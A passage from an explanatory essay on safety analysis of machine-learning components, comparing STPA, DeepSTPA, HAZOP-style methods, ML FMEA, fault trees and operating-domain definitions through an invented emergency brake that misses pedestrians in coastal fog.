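The analysts then look for solutions straight away and add detail only where they need it. Thomas's example is the Mars Polar Lander, which shut off its engines in mid-air. In one scenario, the leg sensors correctly show that the lander is in the air, but the computer shuts off the engines anyway. The remedy is a rule that the software must never shut off the engines without an active sign of landing. The real software had no such rule, and according to Thomas, the safety assessment missed this because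 it covered only failures.

In fog, the difference between misread and inadequate feedback decides what the maker should do. If the image shows the person faintly, more foggy training examples may teach the detector to find them. If the image doesn't show the person at all, no amount of training will help, and the car needs another sensor or a lower speed. Meteorologists define visibility $V$ as roughly the distance at which contrast falls to 5%, so at a distance $d$ the remaining fraction is about

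$$0.05^{\,d/V}$$

In fog with a visibility of 50 metres, a person keeps about 55% of their contrast at 10 metres but only 10% at 39 metres. On the dry test track, those are about the distances a car needs to stop from 50 km/h and 100 km/h once the brakes take effect. The same fog can therefore be a training problem at 50 km/h and a sensor problem at 100 km/h.

### From a missed pedestrian to the collection plan

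Repeatedly asking why UCA-1 occurred on the foggy coast leads to causes outside the car. The controller did not brake because its process model contained no person. The person was missing from the model because the camera image had little contrast and the detector did not find them. The detector's training data contained few foggy images. The data team had collected few because its plan assumed the weather of a drier region. Nobody corrected the plan after sales began on the coast, because the data team received no information from the cars.

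Every link in this chain rests on an assumption that someone could have tested.

| Link | Assumption | Test | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No braking for a person in fog | The brake works in any weather in which people drive. | Drive at a dummy on a closed track, in fog of measured density. | In fog, the brake must act in time in an agreed share of encounters, or the car must warn the driver that it is unavailable. |
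| Process model without a person | No detection means that nobody is there. | Compare the detector's output with the known position of the dummy. | The controller must distinguish "clear road" from "view too poor to tell". |
| Low contrast in the image | At stopping distance, the image still shows a person. | Ask people to find the pedestrians in images where the detector missed them. | The car must estimate visibility and limit its speed, or carry a sensor that works in fog. |
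| Little fog in the data | A 1% share of foggy examples is enough to learn from. | Retrain with more fog and compare the misses on separate foggy images. | Training data and tests must each include enough examples of every density of fog. |
| Plan made for another region | Customers drive in the weather of the collection region. | Compare weather records from both regions. | The maker must not sell the car in a new region until the data team has made this comparison. |
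| No feedback from service | Someone would notice if conditions changed. | Send a made-up report of frequent fog from a test car and see whether it reaches the data team. | Cars must report poor visibility and missed pedestrians, and the data team must review the reports at fixed intervals. |

The requirement to recognise a poor view is probably the most useful. Leveson and Thomas warn of controllers that fall back on a default value when feedback is missing, and "no person" is such a default. A controller that could register "view too poor to tell" would also cope better with a dirty windscreen, a low sun or sleet, whereas adding foggy images to the training data helps only in fog. But the controller would need a reliable way to recognise a poor view, and the engineers would have to test that too.

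Feedback from service is harder to arrange than the table suggests, because a missed pedestrian leaves no record. If the process model shows a clear road, nothing triggers the car to save the image. A maker who collects reports only when the automatic brake acts will learn of correct stops and false alarms, but not of misses. The cars could also save images whenever the driver brakes hard and the detector has found nobody. This would still leave out cases where neither the driver nor the detector reacted, which only crash reports can supply.

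The last links also form a control loop. The data team is a controller, the dataset is the process it controls, and "collect foggy scenes" is one of its commands. Fog was common in service, but the team did not give that command because its own process model, here a belief about the weather, was out of date. Both the detector and the team lacked the feedback that would have corrected them.

### What a neural network's process model can be

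An analyst can look up the process model in the aircraft brake's software because a labeled variable records whether the aircraft has landed. Most variables inside a neural network are unlabeled, so "process model" can mean several things there.

In the hypothetical car, the detector passes a result, "person" or "no person", to the conventional code. This result serves as the process model, which the network updates. Thomas's diagram of a generic controller has a separate box for this updating, which he calls interpretation. This arrangement lets analysts record the result and compare it with what was actually on the road.

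Other designers train a single network to turn images directly into brake commands, which leaves no intermediate result to record. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) apply STPA to the development and use of AI systems. They suggest that the process model can include the network's latent representation, the numbers it computes between input and output. But the developers they spoke to had little insight into these representations or control over them. A claim that the network's process model was wrong is therefore hard to verify, because nobody can say which of the numbers stands for a person.

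A controller's process model can also be contained in its fixed parameters. Leveson and Thomas note that the settings of a conventional feedback controller represent beliefs about how the machine responds. By the same reasoning, the parameters of a network that converts camera images into brake commands contain an assumption about tyre grip that was fixed during training. Worn tyres make that assumption false, and the network cannot correct it from camera images.

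For reinforcement learning, Rismani and colleagues describe an agent whose process model is a map of its environment and whose control algorithm is a reward model. This description fits less well with the many agents that keep no map and only estimate how much future reward each action will bring. In many designs, the reward is used during training but does not directly determine the agent's actions in service, so it belongs to the loop in which developers shape the agent.

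Whichever meaning of "process model" analysts adopt, they can test for situations in which the controller acts as if the road were clear when someone is there. They can add people, fog and lighting changes to the scene one at a time and observe the controller's command. These tests show where the process model is wrong, even if analysts haven't settled what it consists of.

### Putting developers into the control structure

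STPA has long been able to cover development as well as operation. One of Leveson and Thomas's example diagrams, for a typical regulated industry, shows development on one side and operation on the other. Few analysts of learning systems have modelled both. For *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) searched titles and abstracts for work that combines STPA with machine learning or autonomous systems, and kept 31 of the 144 papers they found, published between 2015 and 2023. Only two of the 31 modelled the development process as well as operation, and none analysed the inside of a component. Development may not have mattered equally in all 31, which include analyses of an automatic crane and a smart television, but the most common subject was self-driving cars, whose behaviour depends heavily on training.

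Qi and colleagues propose an extension called DeepSTPA, which adds the stages of a learned component's life to the diagram: data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment. Developers at each stage give commands, such as a choice of data or settings, and the results pass to the next stage. DeepSTPA also divides the network into its layers and treats what each layer passes on as part of the control loop.

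Their worked case is an emergency brake that learned by reinforcement. Its network estimates the future reward of each possible action. Here the developers prepare simulated scenarios and a reward function in place of a dataset. The analysis finds, among others, these unsafe control actions:

- The developers write an incomplete reward function, for instance one that leaves out a secondary goal.
- They choose wrong training settings.
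- The finished component does not give the correct action signal.
- The *kernel size* or *stride* in a convolutional layer is too large. (Such a layer slides a small window, the kernel, across the image, and the stride is the number of pixels it moves each time.)
- The estimated reward of the best action differs from the true one.

An analysis of the car alone would have found the incorrect action signal. It could not have listed the incomplete reward function as an unsafe action, because its diagram would not have included the developer who wrote the function. In the fog example, DeepSTPA would include the data team in the diagram from the start, and its standard label "incomplete" would fit the data collection plan well.

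Qi and colleagues then compare DeepSTPA with an earlier STPA of an emergency brake. They rate the older analysis as identifying hazards and causes "partially" and their own as doing so "comprehensively". They also rate DeepSTPA high in cost and difficulty, and STPA low. They made these ratings themselves and report no hazard count or outside check. A larger drawing with more commands will produce a longer list, whether or not the additional entries matter. The comparison also assigns STPA to the operation phase only. Most of the surveyed analyses do cover only that phase, but Leveson and Thomas do not limit the method to it.

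Rismani and colleagues concentrate on the organisation rather than the layers. Their guideline, PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), comes from three real projects. In the Netherlands, a linear regression program will warn doctors of sepsis in premature babies. In Canada, a reinforcement learning agent will set insulin doses in an artificial pancreas. In the third project, artists use text-to-image generators to make storyboards. For each project, the lead author drew three control diagrams covering the use of the system and parts of its development.

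In the sepsis project, the controllers include the teams that collect and process the data and the manager of the hospital database, while the dataset is a controlled process. Some parts have no fixed role. If doctors may ignore the sepsis warning, the program supports their decisions, but if the hospital obliges them to act on it, the program in effect controls the doctors. Similarly, the role of an emergency brake depends on whether the driver can override it.

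Missing feedback between teams was a common scenario across the three projects. Developers often train a model on data that another group collected and processed earlier, and nothing the developers learn about the model's weaknesses gets back to that group. This supports the last link of the fog chain with evidence from practice.

Rismani and colleagues also use the enlarged drawing to separate causes that look alike from outside. If a doctor misdiagnoses a baby after a misleading alert, the cause may be a condition missing from the training data, a flaw in the training itself, the doctor's misunderstanding of the alert, or more than one of these. An accuracy test of the program alone could give good results without revealing the doctor's misunderstanding.

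They believe traditional STPA does not typically consider scenarios that arise from a system's changing abilities, for example after retraining. That overstates the difference, since Leveson and Thomas already list control algorithms that become inadequate over time. The evidence is a more serious weakness. The sepsis analysis drew mainly on a published article and a preliminary meeting with the developers, while the storyboard analysis drew on eight interviews and a workshop. The lead author compared the resulting hazards with the literature and experts' opinions, but not with harm that later occurred.

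### Causes and guesses

Any analysis that looks for causes inside a network can end up listing guesses, as DeepSTPA does when it lists a large kernel. Qi and colleagues say that a larger kernel extracts less information and so degrades performance. A larger stride does skip over detail, but a larger kernel also takes in more of a pedestrian's surroundings, which can help or hurt. The case study contains no experiment with a different kernel.

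Engineers could test whether kernel size affects the number of missed pedestrians by retraining the network with a smaller kernel and leaving the data and all other settings unchanged. Training involves chance, so they would need to repeat both versions from several random starting points. If the difference in missed pedestrians exceeds the variation between repeats, kernel size matters for that network. The scarcity of fog in the training data is a plausible reason for the misses, but it is also a guess until someone retrains the detector with more fog.

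The entry also breaks STPA's rules, since a kernel size is neither a command nor a context. A stricter analyst might write, "The model team chooses a large stride when distant pedestrians fill only a few pixels." This version states who makes the choice and when it would do harm, which suggests a test.

Some of DeepSTPA's remedies are equally general. The suggested causes of the wrong reward estimate include poor generalisation and too few informative rewards, which are common problems throughout reinforcement learning. One resulting requirement is to replay past experience during training, but the diagram of the training stage already includes settings for a replay buffer.

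Qi and colleagues have a reasonable answer to part of this criticism. They argue that engineers understand how conventional components work but not how networks do, and that engineers cannot identify a cause in the architecture, the training or the data from failures in service alone. They also say that a more complete list of causes needs experts in the learning method, as any STPA needs experts in its subject. Their arguments justify looking inside the network but not treating what one finds there as a cause, and their list would be more useful if it marked each entry as tested or untested.

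### Who decides that the list is complete

Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe control action "provably complete". This is correct, because at any moment a controller either gives a command or does not, and the timing types cover when a command starts and ends. But the proof does not cover the contexts that make a control action unsafe. UCA-1 led to fog because someone thought of fog, and having a complete set of types would not ensure that they also considered sleet.

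Thomas addresses completeness in a companion tutorial, *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (2024). He says the four broad scenarios give reviewers clear criteria for when to stop, make it possible to prove coverage, and reduce the influence of the individual analyst. He lists trials since 2016 in nuclear power, space flight, aviation, cars and software, and reports that the new procedure found overlooked scenarios in all of them. He concedes the procedure has more rules and takes longer to learn.

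The main evidence for the procedure comes from Thomas, who wrote it. His result is encouraging, but it also means that earlier analysts stopped too soon. There is no comparable figure for what the new procedure misses. Reviewers can use its criteria to check whether the analysts have examined every part of the drawing, which is useful, but a drawing of the brake doesn't list the coastal weather conditions the brake may face.

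Learned controllers make the procedure still harder to apply. When feedback is correct and the controller still acts wrongly, Thomas's search for a reason stops at the controller's boundary. He suggests asking the system's experts why the controller would make such a decision, and in one real project they produced answers in under 15 minutes. An engineer who wrote a controller's code can often explain its decisions, but there may be nobody who can explain those of a trained network. The reason may also be outside the controller, in a dataset that another team collected, and analysts can continue the search only if the drawing of the system includes that team.

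Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios are not exhaustive and that the analysts' views shape the result. They recommend that several analysts with different backgrounds work on the same system and compare their lists. The comparison can also give a rough estimate of how many scenarios everyone missed, by a method ecologists use to estimate the size of animal populations. Suppose one team finds 40 scenarios for the brake and another finds 30, with 20 in common. The second team found half of the first team's list. If it also found about half of all scenarios, the total is about 60. The two lists together contain 50, so about ten are still missing. The estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that all scenarios are equally easy to find. If both teams come from the same dry region, they will tend to overlook the same weather, and the estimate will be too low.

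## Starting from the component: failure modes, guide words and how the methods compare

STPA works down from losses to their causes, whereas several older methods start with the ways a single part could go wrong and work up to the harm. In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), for example, analysts list the ways each part can fail and trace each failure's effect on the whole system. The list for a brake line is short (leak, burst or block). A list for a learned detector is harder to write, because the detector can also cause harm with an answer that nobody would call a failure.

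### Accurate answers that cause harm

In *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, Smith, Denney and Pai (2020) propose a classification that includes such answers. They call an output *accurate* if it is close enough to a reference answer, which is the correct label in supervised learning and the action that earns the most reward in reinforcement learning. They call an output *expected* if it matches what engineers saw when they validated the component before release. Combining the two distinctions gives four *hazard contribution modes*, or ways an output can lead the whole system into a hazardous state.

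Their example of expected and accurate output is a lane-keeping system on a road where a crew has moved the lanes but left traces of the old markings. The training data contained no removed markings. The learned component correctly locates an old marking and accurately measures the distance to it, and the car follows that marking into the neighbouring lane.

Their example of unexpected and accurate output comes from an unmanned aircraft trained by reinforcement learning to avoid collisions. Banking left is often a good way to avoid another aircraft, so the controller learned to do it. But when two aircraft meet head-on, the rules of the air require both to bank right. If the controller banks left and the human pilot of the other aircraft follows the rules, the two aircraft turn into each other's path.

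In both examples, the reference answer leaves out something that safety depends on. The lane labels record where the paint is but not whether it still applies, and the reward does not include the rules of the air. Training the component to match the same reference more closely would not help. The engineers have to correct the reference. This is also true if the aircraft's action is considered inaccurate because the reward function was wrong, and Salay and colleagues did treat a similar case as a fault in the reward.

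Smith and colleagues also separate three limits that engineers might otherwise treat as one: the largest error that counts as accurate, the largest that the requirements allow, and the largest that is safe. Suppose a lane estimate counts as accurate within 10 cm and the requirements allow 20 cm. If roadworks leave the car only 8 cm of clearance, an estimate that is off by 9 cm is accurate and meets the requirements but is unsafe.

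The emergency brake could contribute to a hazard in all four modes:

| Mode | Example for the brake |
|---|---|
| Expected and accurate | The detector correctly reports a person behind a roadside barrier, as it did in tests, and the car brakes hard in front of a lorry. |
| Expected with error | The detector misses people in fog as often as it did in tests, and the car does not slow. |
| Unexpected and accurate | A controller answers "wait", which was right for every tyre in the training data, but this car's tyres are worn. |
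| Unexpected with error | The detector misses a person in sleet, which no test included. |

### Why some outputs come as a surprise

Smith and colleagues suggest dataset shift (also called distribution shift) and insufficient validation as the two main reasons for unexpected output. They call this a hypothesis and report no experiment, but the reasoning is sound. If a component behaves in service in a way it never did in validation, either the conditions have changed or the validation did not cover them well enough. In their example of unexpected output with error, a detector scores well on average but misses a pedestrian in dark clothing against a dark background, a rare combination that a test can easily leave out.

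The invented brake suggests that validation matters more than shift. Its average failure rate is 0.03%, but it fails in 0.41% of encounters on the foggy coast. The higher rate will surprise engineers who know only the average, but those who measured the failure rate in fog separately and know how common fog is on the coast could have predicted it, even though the shift is the same. Whether an output is expected therefore depends on what the engineers know as well as on what the component does.

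This makes the boundary between the modes hard to draw. Smith and colleagues class the removed lane markings as expected, although the training data contained no examples of them, and they acknowledge that the causes of the modes overlap. They separate expected from unexpected output mainly because the remedies differ. Engineers can prevent a problem they expect by changing the data or the training objective. They rely more on checks during operation and a safe way to disengage the component for problems they don't expect.

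### Guide words at three levels

*Hazard and operability analysis* (HAZOP) comes from the chemical industry, where engineers needed a systematic way to find what could go wrong in a plant. They divide the plant into nodes, such as a pipe or a tank, and combine each property of a node, such as flow, with a fixed list of *guide words*, including "no", "less", "more", "early" and "part of". For example, combining "no" with "flow" gives the deviation "no flow". A team of experts then asks what would cause this deviation, what its consequences would be and how to prevent it.

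*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) adapts HAZOP to learned components. The adapted method, HILLS, has three levels: the system in operation, the life cycle of the learned component, and the inside of the network. The paper tries it on an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and an object detector to find a dock, then steers into it.

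At the system level, Qi and colleagues use the guide word "no" to identify the failure "no action", in which the vehicle receives no commands, drifts in the current and may enter an unsafe area. One cause is a temporary loss of camera data, and the remedies include an acoustic guidance system as a second way to find the dock. At the life-cycle level, "wrong label" leads to low accuracy, and the remedy is to check the labels. They call such a result a *latent hazard*, because a mislabelled image harms nobody until the vehicle acts on what it learned from that image. Inside the network, "wrong extracting" describes a layer that picks out the wrong features.

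Some of the guide words needed new meanings. "Less" meant too little water in a chemical plant and now means too little data. Others are new, such as "perturbed" for data that an attacker has altered. For the emergency brake, the worksheet might contain one row for each level:

| Level and node | Deviation | Result | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System: camera to detector | No visible person in the image | The car does not slow for a person (hazard) | Fog at 100 km/h | Limit the speed in poor visibility |
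| Life cycle: data collection | Less fog than in service | Many misses in fog (latent hazard) | The collection plan assumed a drier region | Set a minimum number of foggy scenes |
| Inside the network: feature extraction | Wrong features | The detector relies on sharp outlines (latent hazard) | Few blurred outlines in training, untested | Lower the contrast of some training images and compare the misses |

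The guide words help most in the middle row. An analyst who has to combine "less" with "data collection" will ask what there is less of, and fog is one possible answer. But the analyst still has to think of fog, just as an analyst using STPA still had to think of the weather after listing every unsafe control action.

Qi and colleagues also suggest connecting causes across levels by looking for the same guide word at two levels. For example, "no localisation" in the learned component may explain "no action" in the vehicle. They concede that this works only in the ideal case where experts happen to choose identical words. Matching guide words would not connect "less fog" to "no visible person", and it should not, because at 100 km/h the person may be invisible however much fog the training data contain.

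Their rule for when to stop is more useful. They assume problems are easier to fix at the higher levels, so a team can skip the inside of the network if it has found and dealt with every hazard above it. For the brake, a lower speed limit in fog could make a question about outlines unnecessary. Qi and colleagues illustrate the method with the underwater vehicle but do not compare the results with those of ordinary HAZOP.

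### A worksheet for the learning pipeline

Manufacturers also apply FMEA to processes, such as the steps of an assembly line. A team rates each possible failure, usually from 1 to 10, on how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect. The product of the three ratings is the *risk priority number*, and the team deals with the failures with the highest numbers first.

*Introducing The ML FMEA*, by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (most of them at Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks), treats the development of a learned component as such a process. It divides development into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback from service, and lists typical failures, causes and remedies for each. For example, data collection can take so long that the season changes, or a test set that does not represent the real world can give false confidence. A model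 that keeps learning after release can also pick up something nobody has validated, and the listed remedy is to switch off such learning.

One row for the emergency brake, written here as a column with invented ratings, might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Pipeline step | Collect data |
| Failure mode | Too little fog for the region of sale |
| Effect | The detector misses people in fog, and the car does not slow |
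| Cause | The collection plan covers only a drier region |
| Current practice | Drivers record varied scenes, with no minimum for fog |
| Severity × occurrence × detection | 10 × 3 × 8 = 240 |
| Action | Compare weather records before each new sales region, and set a minimum for fog |
| Owner | Data team |

The occurrence rating of 3 assumes that the maker sells the car mainly in the drier region. On the coast, the same plan would almost certainly collect too little fog data, so the rating might be 9 and the priority number 720, even though the development process is unchanged. The worksheet therefore depends on deployment conditions, as the brake's safety does, and the team has to fill it in again for each region.

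Multiplying ratings can also give very different failures the same score. A nuisance rated 4 for severity, 10 for occurrence and 6 for detection also scores 240, although it would not injure anyone.

Some of Schmitt and colleagues' remedies do not match the failures they are meant to address. For a wrong choice of algorithm they recommend tuning its settings, and for poorly designed input features they recommend documenting the transformations. Documentation may help someone find the mistake later but does not prevent it. They present the method as a checklist and a record for safety assessors, and it seems well suited to both uses. They say they have yet to demonstrate its benefits.

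### Fault trees and shared causes

FMEA considers one failure at a time, but many accidents involve several. A *fault tree* starts from an unwanted event and breaks it down into combinations of simpler events. An OR gate means that any one of the events below it is enough to cause the event above, and an AND gate means that all of them must happen together. Analysts assign a probability to each of the simplest events and use these to calculate the probability of the event at the top. For an AND gate, they multiply the probabilities of the events below it if those events are independent.

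A learned component often breaks that independence. In the invented example, the car hits a person if the automatic brake fails AND the driver fails to brake. Let condition $i$ have share $q_i$ of encounters in service, let the brake fail in a fraction $b_i$ of them and let the driver fail in a fraction $d_i$. If the two fail independently within each condition, the true probability and the one from multiplied averages are

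$$\sum_i q_i\, b_i\, d_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Big(\sum_i q_i\, b_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i q_i\, d_i\Big)$$

Suppose drivers fail in 5% of encounters in clear air and 30% in fog. On the coast, where 20% of encounters happen in fog, drivers fail in 10% overall and the brake fails in 0.41%. Multiplying these averages gives about 0.04% for both failing. The true figure is 0.80 × 0.01% × 5% + 0.20 × 2% × 30% ≈ 0.12%, three times as high, because fog makes it harder for both the driver and the camera to see, so their failures tend to happen together.

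A second detector would raise the same problem if the maker trained it on the same data. Smith and colleagues recommend redundant components that are "sufficiently diverse", which here means components that do not share a weakness in fog. Analysts can correct the tree by calculating it separately for each condition they have thought of. They can also use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on its causes, so that fog can influence both the driver and the brake. Qi and colleagues propose such networks to connect the levels of HILLS, but the probabilities in their example are illustrative, and they call using the networks in practice an open challenge.

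Fault trees also miss the kind of hazard that Smith and colleagues set out to capture. An analyst who writes "detector fails" at the bottom of the tree leaves out the case where the detector correctly follows an old lane marking.

### Which method finds more

Leveson and Thomas claim in the *STPA Handbook* that STPA found all the causal scenarios that older methods found, plus others that often involved software, and took less time and money. They are leading proponents of STPA, so the claim needs support from people with less at stake. It also depends on what counts as one scenario. An analyst who lists thin fog, thick fog and fog at night separately would count three scenarios, while another might count them as one.

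Sun, Li and Zio compared HAZOP, FMEA, STPA and FRAM on automatic emergency brakes. FRAM looks for accidents that arise when ordinary variations in several functions combine. Qi and colleagues cite this comparison for the view that HAZOP is easier to carry out and clearer to communicate than STPA. That matters to a team with limited time, but it doesn't mean that HAZOP finds more hazards.

Qi and colleagues also used Sun, Li and Zio's STPA analysis as the baseline for rating their own DeepSTPA. They reused part of the earlier rating scale and did not count hazards. Because they extended a finished analysis, theirs could hardly have been less complete.

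The two papers by Qi and colleagues come from largely the same group but lean towards different methods. In the HILLS paper they prefer HAZOP for its simplicity, and in the DeepSTPA paper they call STPA "arguably more effective" for complex systems. They applied both methods to underwater vehicles with similar object detectors, so they could have compared the two lists, but they report no comparison.

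In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) applied SHARD and STPA to the same system and recorded what each method contributed. Their robot has two arms that support patients with limited upper-body strength during breast X-rays, when radiation prevents staff from holding them. A team of radiographers, engineers, computer scientists and lawyers first drew a diagram of the procedure. They then applied SHARD, a version of HAZOP for computer systems with five guide words: omission, commission, early, late and value. Finally, they used STPA to look for unsafe actions by radiographers and patients.

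Many of the hazards involved correct actions at the wrong moment, such as taking an X-ray before the patient was still. The team revised all 19 of its original requirements and added eight. According to its tables, 13 of the 27 changes came from SHARD alone, seven from STPA alone and seven from both.

These numbers do not show that SHARD finds more, because the team restricted STPA to human actions and left out the technical faults that SHARD had already covered. Dividing the work this way would leave gaps in each method's results even if either method could have found every hazard alone. The gaps therefore do not establish the conclusion by Stefanakos and colleagues that either method alone would probably have missed hazards. The overlap between the two lists also cannot be used to estimate how many requirements are missing, because that calculation assumes independent searches and the team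 deliberately kept the overlap small. SHARD contributed to 20 requirements and STPA to 14, with seven in common, so the calculation would give a total of 20 × 14 / 7 = 40, with 13 still missing.

The study also offers limited evidence about learned components, because none of the 27 requirements concerns training data. It does show that a team can trace each design change to the analysis behind it, which would also be useful for the brake.

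A fair comparison would assign several analysts to each method at random and give them all the same system description and number of hours. Judges who did not know which method produced which entry would then merge duplicates and discard entries that make no sense. Neither the DeepSTPA comparison nor the mammography study did this. Until someone runs such a comparison for systems with learned components, it is better to choose a method that suits the question. STPA covers commands and missing feedback, FMEA covers the steps of development, and a fault tree gives a probability for a combination of events that analysts have already identified.

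### Language models as assistants

These analyses are long, which is one reason to want help with them. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate that a system with only 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. They tested whether GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 language model, could write some of these unsafe control actions and scenarios. They gave it the control diagram of an aircraft's wheel brakes from the *STPA Handbook*, with lists of losses and hazards and some worked examples, and asked for 50 of each.

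Annotators familiar with STPA rated 39 of the 50 control actions correct and useful, six correct but useless and five incorrect. They rated 49 of the 50 scenarios correct and useful. Raeisdanaei and colleagues also summarise earlier tests by other groups, in which at most about half of a model's output was correct.

The scenario ratings are hard to accept. The prompt's list of hazards included some from unrelated systems, and 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned these. One describes a satellite that cannot collect scientific data because of a communication error, which has nothing to do with wheel brakes. The annotators still rated all 22 correct and useful. Another scenario lists structural failure of the wing as its only cause, which is the kind of bare factor that Leveson and Thomas warn against.

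Raeisdanaei and colleagues acknowledge that the case is very small and that the model may have seen the handbook during training. They also measured only what share of the suggestions were good, not how many important ones were missing. For example, a model that suggested 50 sensible causes for a missed pedestrian but never mentioned fog would score 100%.

They did measure omissions in a simpler task. For 75 pairs of hazards and losses from the handbook, the model had to decide whether the hazard could lead to the loss. It found every link the handbook lists. It also proposed links that the handbook lacks, which made up half of its answers for a radiation therapy machine. Some of these additions were reasonable, such as the link between a bystander's needless exposure to radiation and physical injury.

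In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used the same model to analyze a program that recommends hiking trails. The model listed 145 losses and 1,159 hazards for 20 groups of affected people, within minutes and for less than two dollars. It then merged the hazards into 50 under human supervision. Hong and colleagues say they would not have thought of some of the hazards, such as recommending a trail in dangerous conditions. Other hazards nearly repeat the loss they are meant to explain. For example, "system does not support user customization" leads to the loss "lack of personalization".

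Hong and colleagues use the example to support a position and did not test its accuracy. They also found that the analysis can quickly become unmanageable. If an engineer needs two minutes to judge each of 1,159 hazards, the review takes almost 39 hours, so most of the work moves from writing the list to reviewing it.

A language model might still help with the gap that the other methods leave. Its training data covers weather in many places, so it could suggest sleet to a team from a dry region. Engineers could test this on a system whose dangerous conditions they already know, by giving the model a description that omits those conditions and counting how many it suggests. The system would have to be one that could not have appeared in the model's training data, and models newer than GPT-4o would need to be tested separately.

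### Predictions and later failures

A method can score well on a count of hazards by producing a long list, or on expert ratings by producing a plausible one. A stronger test would compare the list with what later happens, to see which listed hazards occur and which failures the list missed. This check is absent from the work on hazard contribution modes, HILLS, the ML FMEA and DeepSTPA, and from the mammography study and the two language-model studies. In some cases it was not yet possible. The mammography robot is a prototype, and Stefanakos and colleagues describe their requirements as inputs to later testing, not as proof of safety.

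For the emergency brake, the maker could finalise the list of predicted causes on the day of release and store it where nobody can edit it. Investigators would then classify the cause of each failure in service without seeing the list, and someone else would count how many of those causes were on it. If the list contained fog and worn tyres but most crashes involved a low sun, the analysts would know which part of their method to improve. A predicted cause that has not occurred after a year would not count against the analysts, since it may be rare or the maker may have prevented it because it was on the list.

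## Describing the operating conditions and checking the data against them

The analyses in the last two sections list conditions that could cause trouble. An operating domain also has to cover conditions that aren't expected to cause any, and it has to be exact enough for someone to check the training and test data against it.

### Writing the domain down

Engineers write a domain by choosing attributes, giving each one a permitted range, and listing what they exclude. They usually start from a checklist. *Identifying Effective STPA Control Structures to Characterize SOTIF Areas 1,2,3, and 4* (Yang, Di and colleagues) uses one from NHTSA, the US road-safety agency. Its six headings are physical infrastructure, operational constraints such as speed limits, objects, connectivity, environmental conditions, and zones.

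*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues) divides the parameters for aircraft into three groups. Environmental parameters describe the surroundings, and operational parameters describe what the aircraft is doing, such as its altitude and speed. System health parameters state whether the system must still work with a failed sensor or worn parts. This last group has no obvious counterpart among NHTSA's headings, although worn tyres affect how well an emergency brake works.

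Kaakai and colleagues also let a domain include how often each value occurs. "Fog is rare" then becomes a written entry that the maker has to check before selling the brake on a foggy coast. Part of a domain for the invented brake might look like this:

| Attribute | Permitted | Excluded | Expected in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | 50 m or more | Thicker fog | Below 200 m in at most 1% of encounters |
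| Speed | 10 to 70 km/h, but at most 50 km/h if visibility is below 100 m | Higher speeds | Above 50 km/h in at most 40% of encounters |
| Light | Daylight to unlit night | A low sun straight ahead | Night in about 20% of encounters |
| Tyres and road | Friction coefficient of 0.5 or more | Snow and ice | Below 0.7 in about 15% of encounters |

The speed limit depends on visibility, since a faster car has to detect hazards from farther away. Specifying a separate range for each condition would allow every combination of values within those ranges, but the real operating domain often includes only some of those combinations.

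### The aircraft's domain and the component's

Aircraft designers define an operating domain for the whole aircraft and then allocate parts of it to the subsystems. Kaakai and colleagues follow this allocation down to a learned component used during takeoff. They distinguish the *model*, the learned function, from the *constituent*, which also includes the conventional code that prepares the model's inputs and processes its outputs.

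In their example, the constituent has to work from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4 (40% of the speed of sound) and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. There are too few recorded takeoffs below sea level to train on, so the designers restrict the model to altitudes at or above sea level. The constituent must still handle a takeoff from 500 feet below sea level, for example by passing it to a conventional function. In service, heavy cargo aircraft may exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff. Either the designers didn't intend the system for cargo aircraft, or they missed a requirement.

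Kaakai and colleagues then classify data points by where they lie relative to a domain:

| Kind of point | Position | Example from takeoff | Example for the brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside | An ordinary takeoff | A person in clear daylight at 40 km/h |
| Edge case | One attribute at its limit | Mach 0.1 at sea level | 70 km/h in clear daylight |
| Corner case | Several attributes at their limits | Mach 0.4 at sea level | 50 km/h with 50 m visibility |
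| Outlier | Outside | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 feet | 30 m visibility |
| Inlier | Apparently inside, because of a data error | The same point, recorded at 2,000 feet | 30 m visibility, recorded as 300 m |
| Novelty | Inside by the listed attributes, but outside if the list were complete | A takeoff in warmer air than the training data contain | A person in sleet |

Whether a point is an edge case or a corner case depends on the domain. Mach 0.4 at sea level is a corner case for the model but only an edge case for the constituent, whose domain continues below sea level. Some corners are impossible, such as Mach 0 at 15,000 feet, where there is no runway. An auditor should not report missing data at these points as a gap.

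Inliers and novelties are the hardest to catch because they look normal. A second, independent measurement can expose an inlier. Sleet is a novelty for the brake because the domain above lists visibility but not precipitation. Kaakai and colleagues point out that designers who could detect a novelty in operation would already have included the missing attribute in the domain. An output outside its plausible range may reveal a novelty, but the main remedy is to search thoroughly for attributes before release.

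Their scheme came from an industry committee, and they expect its validation to rest largely on that committee's consensus. They mention trials on collision avoidance and aircraft spacing but report no results from them. They also say aviation standards do not yet include a process for verifying that data cover a domain.

### From the domain to requirements on data

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) works through the example of a component that recognises traffic signs for a self-driving car. Hawkins starts with a tolerable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles and derives a requirement to detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it. Hawkins then translates this into a minimum score of 0.90 on a measure that combines missed, false and misplaced detections. The component must reach that score across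 stated levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, sign obstruction and sign damage, so the data must contain "each viable combination" of these features.

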